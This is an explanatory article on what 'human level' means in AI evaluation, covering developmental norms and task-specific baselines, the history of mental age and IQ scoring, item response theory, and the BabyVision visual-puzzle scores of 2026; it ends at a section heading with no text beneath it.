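# Comparing AI with people: developmental stages or task-specific human baselines

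## What does it mean to say that an AI performs at human level?

People who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems often say that a system performs "at human level", "above experts" or "like a six-year-old". Each phrase compares the system's results on a test with those of a group of people who took the same test, so its meaning depends on who those people were.

Most of these tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. A single question or task in a benchmark is an item. The *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* from ETS, the American organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL exams, counts any accompanying picture or passage, and the answer choices or scoring rules, as part of the item. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks as the AI. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues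 (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, add that the people should work under the same conditions as the system, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools.

"Human level" is an incomplete description unless it specifies which people the AI is being compared with. On MMLU, a long multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, non-specialists recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid online jobs, got 34.5% right. Blind guessing among the four choices would get 25%. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the test and reported the non-specialists' score, estimates expert accuracy at about 89.8%, though no group of experts took the whole test. The estimate is based on 95th-percentile scores of real candidates on the exams behind the questions,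 such as around 87% for US medical licensing, and on educated guesses where no such score was available. An AI that scored 60% would be about 25 points above the non-specialists and 30 points below the expert estimate.

Summaries often leave out this information. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes AI capability as "surpassing human-level performance". One of its charts covers eleven benchmarks, including MMLU. It plots the best model's score each year as a percentage of the human score on the same task, with a single line at 100% for the human baseline. On this scale, the hypothetical 60% on MMLU would be 174% with the online workers as the baseline and 67% with the experts. The chart is a reasonable way to show a trend, but the eleven tasks range from labelling photographs to answering PhD-level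 science questions, and no one kind of person is the obvious comparison for all of them.

Benchmarks often have no human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmarks for vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Fifty-two had no human baseline. Of the 49 that did, 47 gave a numeric human score and only one stated a time limit for the people tested. This is probably partly because benchmark builders mainly want to rank models, which they can do without testing people. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, contrasts them with psychologists, who build a test to measure some ability and then collect evidence that it does so. Expectations are rising where the stakes are higher. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state how many people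 took part, what qualifications they had and how the testers recruited them.

### Two ways of choosing the people

A developmental norm places the AI at an age or a developmental stage, a period of childhood marked by abilities thought to appear together and in a fixed order. The result is often an age equivalent, the age at which the average child gets the same score. Psychologists have scored children this way for more than a century.

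Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to vision in *BabyVision*. They gave 20 visual puzzles to twenty children at each of ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, all from one school population, and allowed each group a 45-minute class period. Most of the leading models of January 2026 scored well below the average three-year-old on the same puzzles. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 percentage points, or four puzzles, below typical six-year-olds. Newer models have since overtaken these scores, but claims that compare a model to a child of a given age remain common.

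Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) worked on a larger scale in *LEVANTE-bench*, with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany and six tasks ranging from vocabulary to mental rotation. Besides overall performance, they examined whether the same items are hard for models and children and whether both choose the same wrong answers, since two test-takers can get equal scores while missing entirely different questions.

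A task-specific baseline compares the AI with a chosen group of people on one task and involves no claim about ages or stages. The group might be novices, ordinary adults, working professionals or experts. For GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the usual comparison is with specialists in the relevant field. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that these specialists average about 70%, while leading models had reached 85 to 88%.

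The same benchmark can support both kinds of comparison. Chen and colleagues also had 16 adults, each with at least a bachelor's degree, complete all 388 items of their full test. The adults averaged 94.1% and Gemini 49.7%. The two approaches differ in how much a listener is likely to infer. Someone who hears "below a six-year-old" thinks of a whole child, who can also tie a shoe and follow a story. But the age label describes only performance on the puzzles, and Chen and colleagues stress that the models that did so badly on them had PhD-level results on language benchmarks.

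People can also read too much into task-specific labels. *Humanity's Last Exam*, which introduces a benchmark of very hard academic questions, says that high accuracy on it would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions with verifiable answers. People who repeat this claim can easily leave out the restriction to such questions. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) uses the exam as an example in a broader case against "human-like" claims. It argues that many benchmarks do not measure what their makers say they measure, and that those who profit most from the comparison with people are those who claim to know the research best. The argument about measurement is the stronger of the two, because a commercial interest in a claim does not make the claim false. Romero and colleagues are also harsh about loose baselines, but they still keep people as the reference. They argue that policymakers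 and the public have intuitions about what humans can and cannot do, and need the comparison to judge what AI might automate and what risks it brings.

### What a score can mean

A raw score means almost nothing by itself. *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (2020) gives the example of a programmer who scores 38 on a test of debugging, the work of finding faults in code. If we know that 38 means the programmer can open the debugging tool and do nothing more, the score is meaningful regardless of who else took the test. Comparison with other developers can also give it meaning, since 38 looks respectable if the average is 42 but dreadful if the average is 400.

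A criterion-referenced score states what the test-taker can do, while a norm-referenced score gives their position among other test-takers. The people used for the comparison are called the norm group or reference population. According to the *Assessment Glossary* of NCME, the American professional body for educational measurement, testers may define this population by age, school grade, clinical status or other characteristics. In ETS's examples, a test score might tell a teacher that a student "can read at the second grade level" or "can decode initial consonants". Only the first statement relies on knowing how second-graders read.

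The claim that an AI performs at "human level" is norm-referenced, meaning that it compares the AI with a group, in this case people. A place on an AI leaderboard is also norm-referenced, but the group consists of other models. Romero and colleagues regard that group as a volatile reference point because models change so quickly. Last year's top score may be average this year, even if the system that earned it hasn't changed. Human populations change far more slowly.

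Criterion-referenced scores avoid this problem but have others. A tester can measure short-term memory by how many two-digit numbers someone remembers, but there is no common scale for comparing that count with, say, a level of skill at monitoring one's own thinking. The scores also depend on how well the test items represent the ability being measured. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) describes an imaginary system that passes a test of recognising whether film reviews are positive by identifying each film and looking up its average rating online. It scores well without being able to judge the tone of a text. The claims that it "can recognise sentiment" and that it "recognises sentiment as well as people do" would both be false, because they rest on the same faulty items.

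Two norm-referenced scores recur throughout the subject. A percentile gives the percentage of the group that scored below the test-taker (conventions for ties differ). A standard score, or z-score, gives the distance from the group's average in units of the group's spread:

z = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of individual scores from the mean. If scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, each z corresponds to a percentile. For example, z = 0 is the 50th percentile and z = +1 is about the 84th.

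ETS warns that equal steps in percentile rank do not represent equal differences in performance. On a bell curve, moving from the 45th to the 55th percentile requires a gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation, while moving from the 90th to the 95th requires more than a third. ETS also warns that percentiles are comparable only when they refer to the same group on the same test. An AI that scores at the 90th percentile of law graduates on one exam and the 95th percentile of schoolchildren on another has not done better on the children's exam in any useful sense.

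### One score and three headlines

In an invented example, an AI system answers 70 of 100 items correctly. Testers give the same items to three groups of people, whose scores follow a bell curve closely enough for a rough conversion to percentiles.

| Group (invented) | Mean | Standard deviation | AI's z-score | AI's percentile in the group | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-year-olds | 50 | 10 | +2 | about 98th | "AI outperforms nearly all six-year-olds" |
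| Adults | 80 | 10 | −1 | about 16th | "AI falls short of the average adult" |
| Specialists | 90 | 5 | −4 | far below the 1st | "AI nowhere near expert level" |

All three headlines accurately describe the same system. A company that wants attention, a critic and a worried regulator could each cite a different row without misreporting a number.

The AI scores 20 points above the average six-year-old and 20 points below the average specialist, but its z-scores are +2 and −4 because the specialists' scores vary less. If specialists' scores follow a bell curve, only about 3 in 100,000 would score as low as the AI. A ratio like the AI Index's would obscure this, because it would put the AI at 78% of the specialist baseline, which sounds close.

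That last figure is also doubtful, because nobody tests 100,000 specialists. With a sample of 20, the testers could report only that the AI scored below all of them, and they would have to infer the rest from an assumed distribution of scores. The assumption is questionable here, since a group that averages 90 on a test with a maximum of 100 can't have scores far above its mean. A z-score of −4 therefore supports little more than the claim that the AI is clearly below the specialists.

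### What people want to know

People who ask whether an AI has reached human level usually have a further question in mind, and the group of people to compare the AI with may depend on that question.

An employer who wants to know whether an AI system can replace a worker would naturally compare it with people who do that job using their usual tools. Knowing that a system beats the average adult at reading X-rays would not help a hospital, because the average adult cannot read them. Even a good professional baseline may not show whether the system can do the job. Burnell and colleagues hold that tests of cognitive ability cannot substitute for trying a system on the actual workflow it is meant for.

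A government may worry that an AI system could help an untrained person do harm, for example by explaining how to make a dangerous pathogen. A score far below that of specialists is little reassurance, because the AI may still offer far more expertise than the person has. A more relevant baseline is what that person could do alone. An uplift study measures the difference directly by comparing people with and without an AI's help. Specialists' results may still help show how much skill the dangerous task requires. *STREAM (ChemBio)* allows evaluations without a human baseline if developers justify the omission and explain how another reference point, such as expert judgment, relates to the risk.

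Comparing an AI system with children may help researchers find out what the system is missing. If three-year-olds solve a puzzle that defeats a model with PhD-level scores elsewhere, Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the model lacks basic visual abilities that people acquire before language. It is less clear how much the children's ages add, because the 16 adults, who scored 94.1%, would have exposed the same gap. The ages add something if the order in which children acquire abilities shows how one ability depends on another, and if any such dependence also holds in machines.

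Others ask whether a system is general, meaning that it matches people across the whole range of thinking. Burnell and colleagues propose testing it on ten broad faculties, including perception, memory and reasoning, and reporting its percentile on each among a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The resulting profile might put a system above the median on nine faculties and far below it on the tenth. Such a system would probably fail at some things that most people can do, which an average over the ten would hide. Romero and colleagues would widen the reference population to everyone alive and put each ability on a common scale, so that the answer no longer depends on which convenient group was chosen. Such a scale might serve several of these purposes at once, or the employer might still need to know how well radiologists perform.

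## What did psychologists learn from norming tests by age?

Scoring people by age grew out of a problem in French schools. In October 1904 the Minister of Public Instruction appointed a commission to arrange teaching for children who could not keep up with ordinary lessons. The commission decided that no child should move to a special class without an examination, but it did not specify what the examiners should ask or how they should compare the child with others. Doctors mostly went by general impression. The psychologist Alfred Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon wanted a common measure instead. *The Development of Intelligence in Children* (Binet and Simon, 1916), the English edition of their papers, cites an asylum physician's account of a child who arrived with certificates from four doctors. The four diagnoses were "imbecile", "idiot", "feeble-minded" and "degenerate", all technical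 terms at the time.

### Mental age

Binet and Simon's first series of tests, in 1905, ran from easy to hard with no ages attached. In *The Development of Intelligence in the Child* (1908), they gave each test an age by trying it on children of successive ages and seeing when most could pass. In one test, children had to count four coins, pointing to each one. Three-year-olds could not do it, and half of the four-year-olds could. At five, only children with marked delays failed, so it became a test for age five. The full scale ran from age three, when a child can point to their nose, eyes and mouth, to age thirteen.

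A child's mental level, which psychologists soon called the mental age, was the highest age at which the child passed all the tests but one, plus a year for every five tests passed beyond that. In 1911 Binet settled on five tests per age and simplified the rule. The mental level became the last age at which the child passed every test, plus a fifth of a year for each further test passed. In his example, an eight-year-old passes all the tests for age six, two for seven, three for eight, two for nine and one for ten. The eight extra passes add 1.6 years, so the child's mental age is 7.6.

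That figure doesn't show that the child failed three tests for seven-year-olds and passed one for ten-year-olds. Binet and Simon found this kind of unevenness in ordinary children and never found an order of difficulty that held for all of them. They could give a child a single level only by adding up many tests under some rule, and they warned that another rule would have given quite different results. They wrote that saying a child of eight has the intelligence of a child of seven "might cause some illusions".

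Binet and Simon checked the scale on 203 boys aged three to twelve in Paris schools. About half, 103, scored exactly at their own age, while 44 were ahead and 56 behind, nearly all by a single year. Binet later explained that they had chosen boys who were making normal progress at school, so the results were weaker confirmation of the scale than they had seemed. When two headmasters tested pupils without selecting them this way, some scored more than two years ahead or behind.

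Binet also changed the ages he assigned to tests. He concluded that the five tests for twelve-year-olds, which included repeating seven digits and finding three rhymes, were too hard for that age, and in 1911 he reassigned all five to age fifteen. A child who could pass them had the same abilities under either version of the scale, but the 1911 version assigned those abilities to an age three years older.

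### Why the IQ stopped being a quotient

A delay of one year is more serious at four than at twelve. The German psychologist William Stern therefore proposed in 1912 that testers divide mental age by actual age. American psychologists multiplied the result by 100:

ratio IQ = 100 × mental age / actual age

A child whose mental age is one year behind their actual age scores 75 at age four but about 92 at age twelve. A six-year-old who performs like the average eight-year-old scores 100 × 8/6, or 133. The formula works fairly well at this age because children improve quickly between six and eight, so a two-year lead reflects a real difference in performance.

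The ratio IQ fails for adults because average scores on these tests level off in the middle or late teens. If they level off at sixteen, an average forty-year-old has a mental age of sixteen and a ratio IQ of 100 × 16/40, or 40, which in a child would indicate a severe disability. Lewis Terman, who produced the main American version of Binet's scale, avoided this by treating every adult as sixteen years old. The average forty-year-old then gets 100, but only because the calculation no longer uses the person's real age. Adults who score above average remain a problem, since a mental age of twenty has no clear meaning if twenty-year-olds score no higher than sixteen-year-olds.

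Even among children, the same ratio IQ could correspond to different percentile ranks at different ages. Suppose that ratio IQs have a standard deviation of 12 at one age and 20 at another. A score of 120 would be at about the 95th percentile at the first age and the 84th at the second.

Stern also conceded, in *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence*, that an average IQ of 100 at every age is not evidence of how children develop, because test makers move items from one age to another until the average comes out that way. Researchers can find out whether a child keeps the same IQ only by testing that child again. Stern reported American retests in which about half of the children's scores changed by less than five points and only about one in twenty by as much as fifteen. He took this as good evidence that IQ measured something fairly stable, but he thought the Americans expected too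 much of it, because it left out interests, special talents and will. He also doubted that the highest scorers would usually be the most creative people.

The steps on an age scale cover equal lengths of time, but Stern saw no way to establish whether a child develops more between six and seven or between ten and eleven. Each age brings new abilities, such as understanding abstract concepts. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget later built this idea into a theory of developmental stages.

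David Wechsler, chief psychologist at Bellevue Hospital in New York, published a test for adults in 1939 and dropped the quotient. He compared each person with people of about the same age, using the standard score z:

deviation IQ = 100 + 15z

If forty-year-olds average 50 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a forty-year-old who scores 50 has an IQ of 100. One who scores 62 has z = 1.2 and an IQ of 118, at about the 88th percentile. A given IQ now marks the same position within an age group at six, forty and seventy. All the major IQ tests use this method today. They have kept the name "intelligence quotient", although they no longer divide by age.

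The deviation score hides growth. A child who develops at the normal rate has an IQ of 100 at six and 100 at sixteen, despite having learned a great deal in between. The same raw score can also yield a higher IQ at seventy than at thirty, because older people on average do worse on some of the tests, especially timed ones. Because the score depends on a person's age group, there is no obvious way to assign one to an AI system, which has no age group.

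### The trouble with age and grade equivalents

Many school and clinical tests still report a more modest version of mental age, called an age equivalent. HMH's *Glossary of Testing, Measurement, and Statistical Terms* bases age equivalents on the median, the score that splits the group in half. A grade equivalent uses school years instead. American publishers usually write it as a grade and a month, so 8.4 means four months into eighth grade.

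These scores appeal to parents and teachers because everyone has some idea of what an eight-year-old is like, but test publishers, among others, warn against them. Pearson's *Interpretation problems of age and grade equivalents* advises against using them to diagnose a child or decide on a placement. The main reason is that the units are unequal. Children learn vocabulary faster when they are young, so a year of age corresponds to many more correct answers at five than at thirteen.

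Suppose the median score on a vocabulary test is 30 at age five, 42 at six, 66 at twelve, 68 at thirteen and 69 at fourteen. Three more correct answers, which could be lucky guesses, would raise a median five-year-old's age equivalent by about three months and a median twelve-year-old's by two years. An AI system's "age" on such a test could likewise rise from twelve to fourteen with only three more correct answers.

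The scores of children of neighbouring ages also overlap a great deal. About half of all eight-year-olds score below the median for their age, and many of them get an age equivalent of seven without anything being wrong. Brookes Publishing's *TILLS Frequently Asked Question*, a guide to a language test, points out that only a few points may separate the distributions of adjacent ages. A deviation score would show that these children are well within the normal range, while calling them "a year behind" suggests a delay.

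Extrapolation makes scores at the ends of the scale unreliable. A publisher might give a test to children in grades two to four, draw a line through the median scores and extend it to grade seven. A "seventh-grade" score is then based on a guess about how seventh-graders would have done. Binet and Simon were more cautious with their own scale. They accepted that a pupil who passed every test for age thirteen might be more advanced than that, but wrote that "our tests do not show us" how much more.

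Even if real seventh-graders had taken the test, people could easily misread the result. A third-grader with a "seventh-grade" score in arithmetic has done as well on third-grade arithmetic as a typical seventh-grader would. The child may never have seen the ratios and negative numbers that seventh-graders study, and the test probably contained none. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong likewise explains that a fourth-grader's score of 6.0 in reading does not show that he can do sixth-grade work. *Interpreting Test Scores for Compensatory Education Students* (Echternacht, 1989) lists misinterpreting grade level among four common mistakes by administrators of programmes for struggling pupils.

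The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education publish the main American guidance on testing, *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. It calls for an explicit warning wherever there is good reason to expect a particular misreading of a score scale. Grade equivalents are an obvious case, since their name suggests the misreading.

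### Who is in the norm sample, and when

Every score so far depends on whom the testers used to set the norms. Binet and Simon had worked in a poor district of Paris. When Ovide Decroly and Julia Degand gave the tests to 43 pupils at their private school in Brussels, the children were on average a year and a half ahead of the norms, and hardly any were behind. Their parents were doctors, lawyers and professors. Some critics concluded that the tests were too easy. Binet and Simon answered that the Brussels children came from wealthier homes and had much smaller classes. The children's lead was greatest on tests that depended on language.

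The Brussels result shows that "a mental age of eight" meant eight by the standard of working-class Paris. If Binet had set his norms in Brussels, the same Parisian children would have looked a year and a half behind. As Binet admitted, the result does not separate the effects of home and school.

A norm sample has to represent the population named in the score, so publishers today usually set quotas from census figures for characteristics such as sex, region, ethnicity and education. The sample must also be large enough at each age, not just in total. The 2014 American edition of Wechsler's test for children used 2,200 children, 200 at each year of age from six to sixteen. The typical error in a group's average due to chance in sampling is roughly the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. On the IQ scale, this is about 1.1 points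 for 200 children and 3.4 points for 20.

The vision study by Chen and colleagues included twenty children per age. That is enough to reveal a large gap between a model and a typical six-year-old, but too few to support fine distinctions or percentiles near the extremes. Testing more children from the same school population would reduce sampling error but would not make the group more representative of six-year-olds in general.

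The date of testing matters because a population's average performance changes over time. James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, compared successive American norm samples in *The Mean IQ of Americans* (1984). People who took both an old test and a newer one tended to score higher on the old one, because its norm sample had set a lower standard. Flynn calculated that average performance had risen by nearly 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978, or about three points a decade. In 1987 he reported gains of between 5 and 25 points in a single generation across fourteen countries. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect.

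If scores rise by three points a decade, a person who would score 100 against current norms would score about 106 against norms from twenty years ago. This can matter a lot near a cut-off, such as when a score of about 70 helps decide whether someone qualifies for disability support. Researchers still dispute the causes, and more schooling, better nutrition and greater familiarity with tests are all plausible. The gains have been much larger on abstract puzzles than on vocabulary or arithmetic, so they are weak evidence that people became more intelligent in general. Testers also can't simply subtract three points a decade from old results, because scores haven't risen everywhere. In Norway, they began to fall among men born after the mid-1970s.

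The shift eventually undermined mental age even for children. Salvia, Ysseldyke and Lee (1975) examined new norms for the Stanford-Binet, a descendant of Binet's scale, in *1972 Revision of the Stanford‐Binet: A Farewell to the Mental Age*. They found that the average mental age of children at a given age no longer equalled that age. An average eight-year-old could therefore have a mental age other than eight, which contradicts the definition of mental age.

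AERA, APA and NCME ask test publishers to report whom they sampled and how, what proportion took part and when testing happened. They also expect publishers to collect new norms often enough to keep scores accurate for as long as a test is on sale. Human baselines for AI would benefit from the same details.

### Glaser's case against ranking

Better norms do not help a teacher who wants to know whether a pupil can do long division. Robert Glaser, an American educational psychologist, made this complaint in *Instructional Technology and the Measurement of Learning Outcomes* (1963). *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an article from the American educators' association ASCD, credits him with introducing criterion-referenced measurement.

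Glaser pictured achievement as a line running from no proficiency to perfect performance. A good test would place a student on that line and show which tasks a student at that point can perform. Class rank does not provide this information because it depends on how good the other students are, so the best student in a weak class may still be incompetent.

He also saw that the aim of ranking people affects which questions a test includes. Makers of norm-referenced tests tend to drop an item that everyone passes or everyone fails, because it doesn't help to separate one student from another. But if everyone fails an item before a course and passes it afterwards, that is excellent evidence that the course worked. A test maker who looks only at differences between students would drop the item both times. Builders of AI benchmarks do something similar when they discard questions that current models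 already answer, which makes the benchmark better at ranking new models but a worse record of what they can do.

The usual reply is that criteria themselves come from norms. Whoever decides that a competent ten-year-old should manage long division has probably watched a lot of ten-year-olds. A standard way of setting a pass mark, named after William Angoff of ETS, shows this dependence. Expert judges imagine a candidate who is only just competent and estimate that candidate's chance of getting each item right. If the estimates for three items are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the pass mark is their sum, 2 out of 3. The judges can hardly make such estimates without thinking of real people they have taught or examined.

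Binet's experience suggests that standards are less accurate when nobody checks them against people. He and Simon had expected children to tell morning from afternoon well before the age of six, but found that they could not. At the time, the official programme for Paris nursery schools included national history, though the oldest pupils were six.

The reply shows that people's performance should inform a criterion, but not that a criterion-referenced score is really a ranking. Once an examiner has decided what a driver must be able to do, one candidate's result no longer depends on how the others drive. Some criteria also depend little on norms. A dose of medicine is safe or unsafe for the patient regardless of how many pharmacists would have calculated it correctly. Glaser's distinction seems sound for tasks like that, but weaker for words like "competent" and "proficient", which usually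 imply a comparison with people.

### Putting people and items on one scale

Binet's uneven children pose a problem for Glaser's line as well. If one child passes test A and fails test B while another does the reverse, the tests do not form a ladder on which everyone climbs the same rungs in the same order. Item response theory, a family of statistical models, deals with this by predicting the chance of success on each item. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest of these models in 1960. It gives each person an ability and each item a difficulty, both on the same scale:

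P(correct) = exp(ability − difficulty) / (1 + exp(ability − difficulty))

exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If a person has an ability of 1.5 and an item has a difficulty of 0.5, the difference is 1, so the chance of a correct answer is 2.718/3.718, or about 73%. If the same person tries an item with a difficulty of 2.5, the difference is −1 and the chance falls to about 27%. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is exactly 50%.

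Half of the four-year-olds Binet tested could count four coins, so a typical four-year-old's ability is roughly equal to the difficulty of that task. If 90% of five-year-olds could do it, their odds of passing would be 9 to 1, and a typical five-year-old would be about 2.2 units higher, since exp(2.2) is about 9. These figures are approximate because children of the same age differ in ability. Binet had to choose an age at which "most" children passed, whereas the model uses the whole pattern of passes and failures and predicts that some children will fail an easy item and pass a harder one.

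A statistician estimates the abilities and difficulties together from a table of people's answers to the items. An examiner can give easy questions to one person and hard ones to another and still compare them, provided that enough shared items or shared test-takers connect the two tests. The examiner can also compare a person's ability with the average for a norm group, or with the difficulty of particular items to see which ones the person will probably get right.

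The units are more consistent than years of mental age, because a gain of one unit always multiplies the odds of success (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) by about 2.7. Psychometricians disagree about whether this makes a unit the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. The zero point is arbitrary, and test makers often put it at the average difficulty of the items.

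Rasch's model also makes three strong assumptions: a single ability accounts for success on all the items, every item separates stronger from weaker test-takers equally well, and no one answers multiple-choice questions correctly by guessing. More elaborate models relax the last two by giving each item extra parameters, which take more data to estimate.

Comparing two groups on one scale also requires measurement invariance, meaning that the test measures the same ability in the same way in both groups. Repeating seven digits was a test for fifteen-year-olds in Binet's last scale, but it is trivial for a language model. If we estimated the item's difficulty from children's answers, we would badly mispredict the model's performance on it, and the model's success would be poor evidence that it could pass the other tests for age fifteen.

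## How do AI systems score on tests that children pass?

Researchers were comparing AI with small children well before the current models existed. In 2018 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced Machine Common Sense, a research programme that aimed partly to build systems that understand objects, places and other agents about as well as children up to 18 months old. Babies can't answer questions, so psychologists show them a possible event and an impossible one, such as a toy passing through a wall, and time how long they look at each. A longer look at the impossible event suggests that it surprised them. DARPA's programme adapted this method by having machines rate how plausible a scene was.

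In *Benchmarking Progress to Infant-Level Physical Reasoning in AI* (2022), Luca Weihs and colleagues introduced InfLevel, which tests three principles that infants seem to grasp: objects move along continuous paths, solid objects do not pass through each other, and unsupported objects fall. They tested ten video-understanding systems across 60 experiments, and the systems performed at or near chance on all three principles. The comparison with infants relies on earlier psychology experiments, not on babies who took InfLevel.

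*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 AI systems on the same tasks. Players looked for food in a simulated arena, with puzzles borrowed from research on animal minds. The children and the AI systems did about equally well at getting around, and both did badly at using tools. The children did much better when they had to take a detour or remember food that had gone out of sight, so in this small study, whether the machines were worse than children depended on the task.

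### BabyVision in January 2026

The best-known recent comparison is BabyVision. Chen and colleagues used textbooks for children under twelve and standard tests of visual development to draw up 22 types of puzzle. Eight types involve spotting fine differences, five following a line or path, five imagining objects in three dimensions, and four working out a pattern. For each type, they picked four or five example images and searched the web for similar ones, which gave them about 4,000 candidates. They discarded images that contained a lot of text or required cultural knowledge. Annotators wrote a question, an answer and a worked solution for each suitable image, and the team kept a puzzle only if two independent experts agreed on it. About two-thirds of the remaining 388 puzzles require a written answer, and the rest are multiple choice.

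On this full set, the 16 adults averaged 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7%, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 34.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 14.2%. The best model with freely downloadable weights scored 22.2%. The model scores are averages over three runs, and each commercial model used its highest reasoning setting if it had one.

The gap varied widely by type of puzzle. Adults made no mistakes when counting the blocks in a drawing of a stack, including blocks hidden behind others, while the best model scored 20.5%. On puzzles that involve telling crossing lines apart, Gemini scored 83.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 55.6%, but several other models scored zero. Models did best on patterns whose rule is easy to put into words, such as a shape that rotates by a fixed amount at each step. The scores for individual types are rough because there are fewer than 18 puzzles per type on average.

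Chen and colleagues think that the models lose information when they turn a picture into words. In one puzzle, tangled lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. In its written reasoning, Gemini describes the cup's line curving left, down and along the bottom, but it switches to a different line at a crossing and swaps two of the three bins in its answer. A person would follow the line by eye or with a finger and would not need to describe it. Chen and colleagues' explanation fits the errors well, but it rests mostly on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they reached their answers.

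The children took a separate version with 20 puzzles because few three-year-olds would sit through all 388. Their results cast doubt on Chen and colleagues' description of the test as a set of basic tasks that even three-year-olds "can solve effortlessly". Gemini beat the average three-year-old but trailed the average six-year-old by about 20 points, so the three-year-olds must have missed over a fifth of the puzzles on average. The adults also missed about a fifth of the puzzles on unfolding a cube and on finding two identical figures. Despite its name, much of BabyVision, which includes metro maps and paper folding, is too hard for babies, and some of it is hard for graduates.

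### The scores since then

The January scores went out of date within months. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, a release announcement from February 2026, reported 43.3% for the company's new model, or 52.3% with a code interpreter, a tool that lets a model write and run small programs while it works on a question. By August, the Qwen team was reporting 82.0% without the tool and 91.3% with it for Qwen3.8-Max, in a release post that Tabbit's *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026) reproduces. The team also published results for a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B.

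| Model or group | Reported in 2026 | Without code tools | With code tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | January | 49.7% | – |
| Qwen3.5 | February | 43.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | August | 55.9% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | August | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August | 42.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August | 65.5% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August | 65.7% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August | 82.0% | 91.3% |
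| 16 adults | January | 94.1% | – |

Kimi (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI's July page introducing its Kimi K3 model, gives the same scores with tools for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, down to the decimal. Two companies are unlikely to get identical results from separate runs, so both probably used the same set of measurements. Kimi K3 scored 85.7% with Python.

The most surprising result is Claude Fable 5's, which was worse than Gemini's January score without tools but within four points of the adults' 94.1% with them. Tools presumably help because a program can enlarge part of an image or compare two patches pixel by pixel. This makes it hard to say which score to compare with the adults'. The scores with tools show whether a system can solve such puzzles by any means, and by that measure the gap has nearly closed. The scores without tools seem more relevant to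 Chen and colleagues' original question, which was whether models have the basic visual abilities that people acquire before language. But a child would not be marked down for tracing a maze with a finger, which also uses more than eyesight.

In January, Chen and colleagues found that larger versions of the same model did somewhat better, from 13.1% at 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 22.2% at 235 billion. They suggested that progress might need new designs or training methods, not just more size. They seem to have been right about size. Without tools, Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter model rose from 28.9% in its April version to 65.7% in its August version, far above January's 235-billion-parameter model. Such fast improvement at the same size makes the weakness look like a gap in training rather than a limit on what such models can learn to see.

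Some of the improvement may also come from practice on similar puzzles. Chen and colleagues released the test publicly and collected 1,400 training examples by the same method to study how training affects the score. Several of them work at Alibaba or Moonshot AI, two of the companies that later reported high scores. None of this is improper, and a company that learns its model is bad at following lines should probably train it to do better. But the children had not spent months on thousands of BabyVision-style puzzles, and the score of a child who had would not be a good measure of what is normal at that age.

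Practice on this one test is unlikely to be the full explanation. Qwen3.8-Max scored 17 points higher than Alibaba's earlier Qwen3.7-Plus on BabyVision without tools, and 12 points higher on PerceptionBench, a benchmark of basic visual perception from Alibaba's competitor Moonshot AI. Memorising BabyVision's puzzles would not explain the gain on PerceptionBench.

### Why 82% is not an age

In January, Gemini scored between the three-year-olds and the six-year-olds. Qwen3.8-Max's 82% cannot be matched to an age because it is a score on the full set of 388 puzzles, and the children took only 20.

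The two versions might be about equally hard, since Chen and colleagues chose the 20 to be representative. Even then the conversion would be very loose. Suppose that the 20 puzzles were a random draw from the 388. A model that solves 82% of the full set would solve 16.4 of them on average, but the luck of the draw would matter a lot:

standard error = √(0.82 × 0.18 / 20) ≈ 0.086

That is 8.6 percentage points, so the model would usually solve between 13 and 19 of the 20 puzzles, or 65% to 95%. This range is wider than the gap between Gemini and the six-year-olds, so the same model could be given quite different "ages" depending on which puzzles the researchers picked.

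Item response theory is a more careful way to connect two tests, if enough test-takers have done both. The adults answered the full set, but they got nearly everything right, so their answers are little help in telling which items are harder. The models' scores vary more, which makes them more useful, but linking the tests through the models would assume that puzzles that are hard for models are also hard for children. Measurement invariance requires this, and the crossing lines suggest otherwise. It would be simpler to run Qwen3.8-Max on the 20 puzzles, with and without code, and report both scores next to the children's. The result would still not cover ages below three or between the four ages that Chen and colleagues tested.

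### KidVis and its three children

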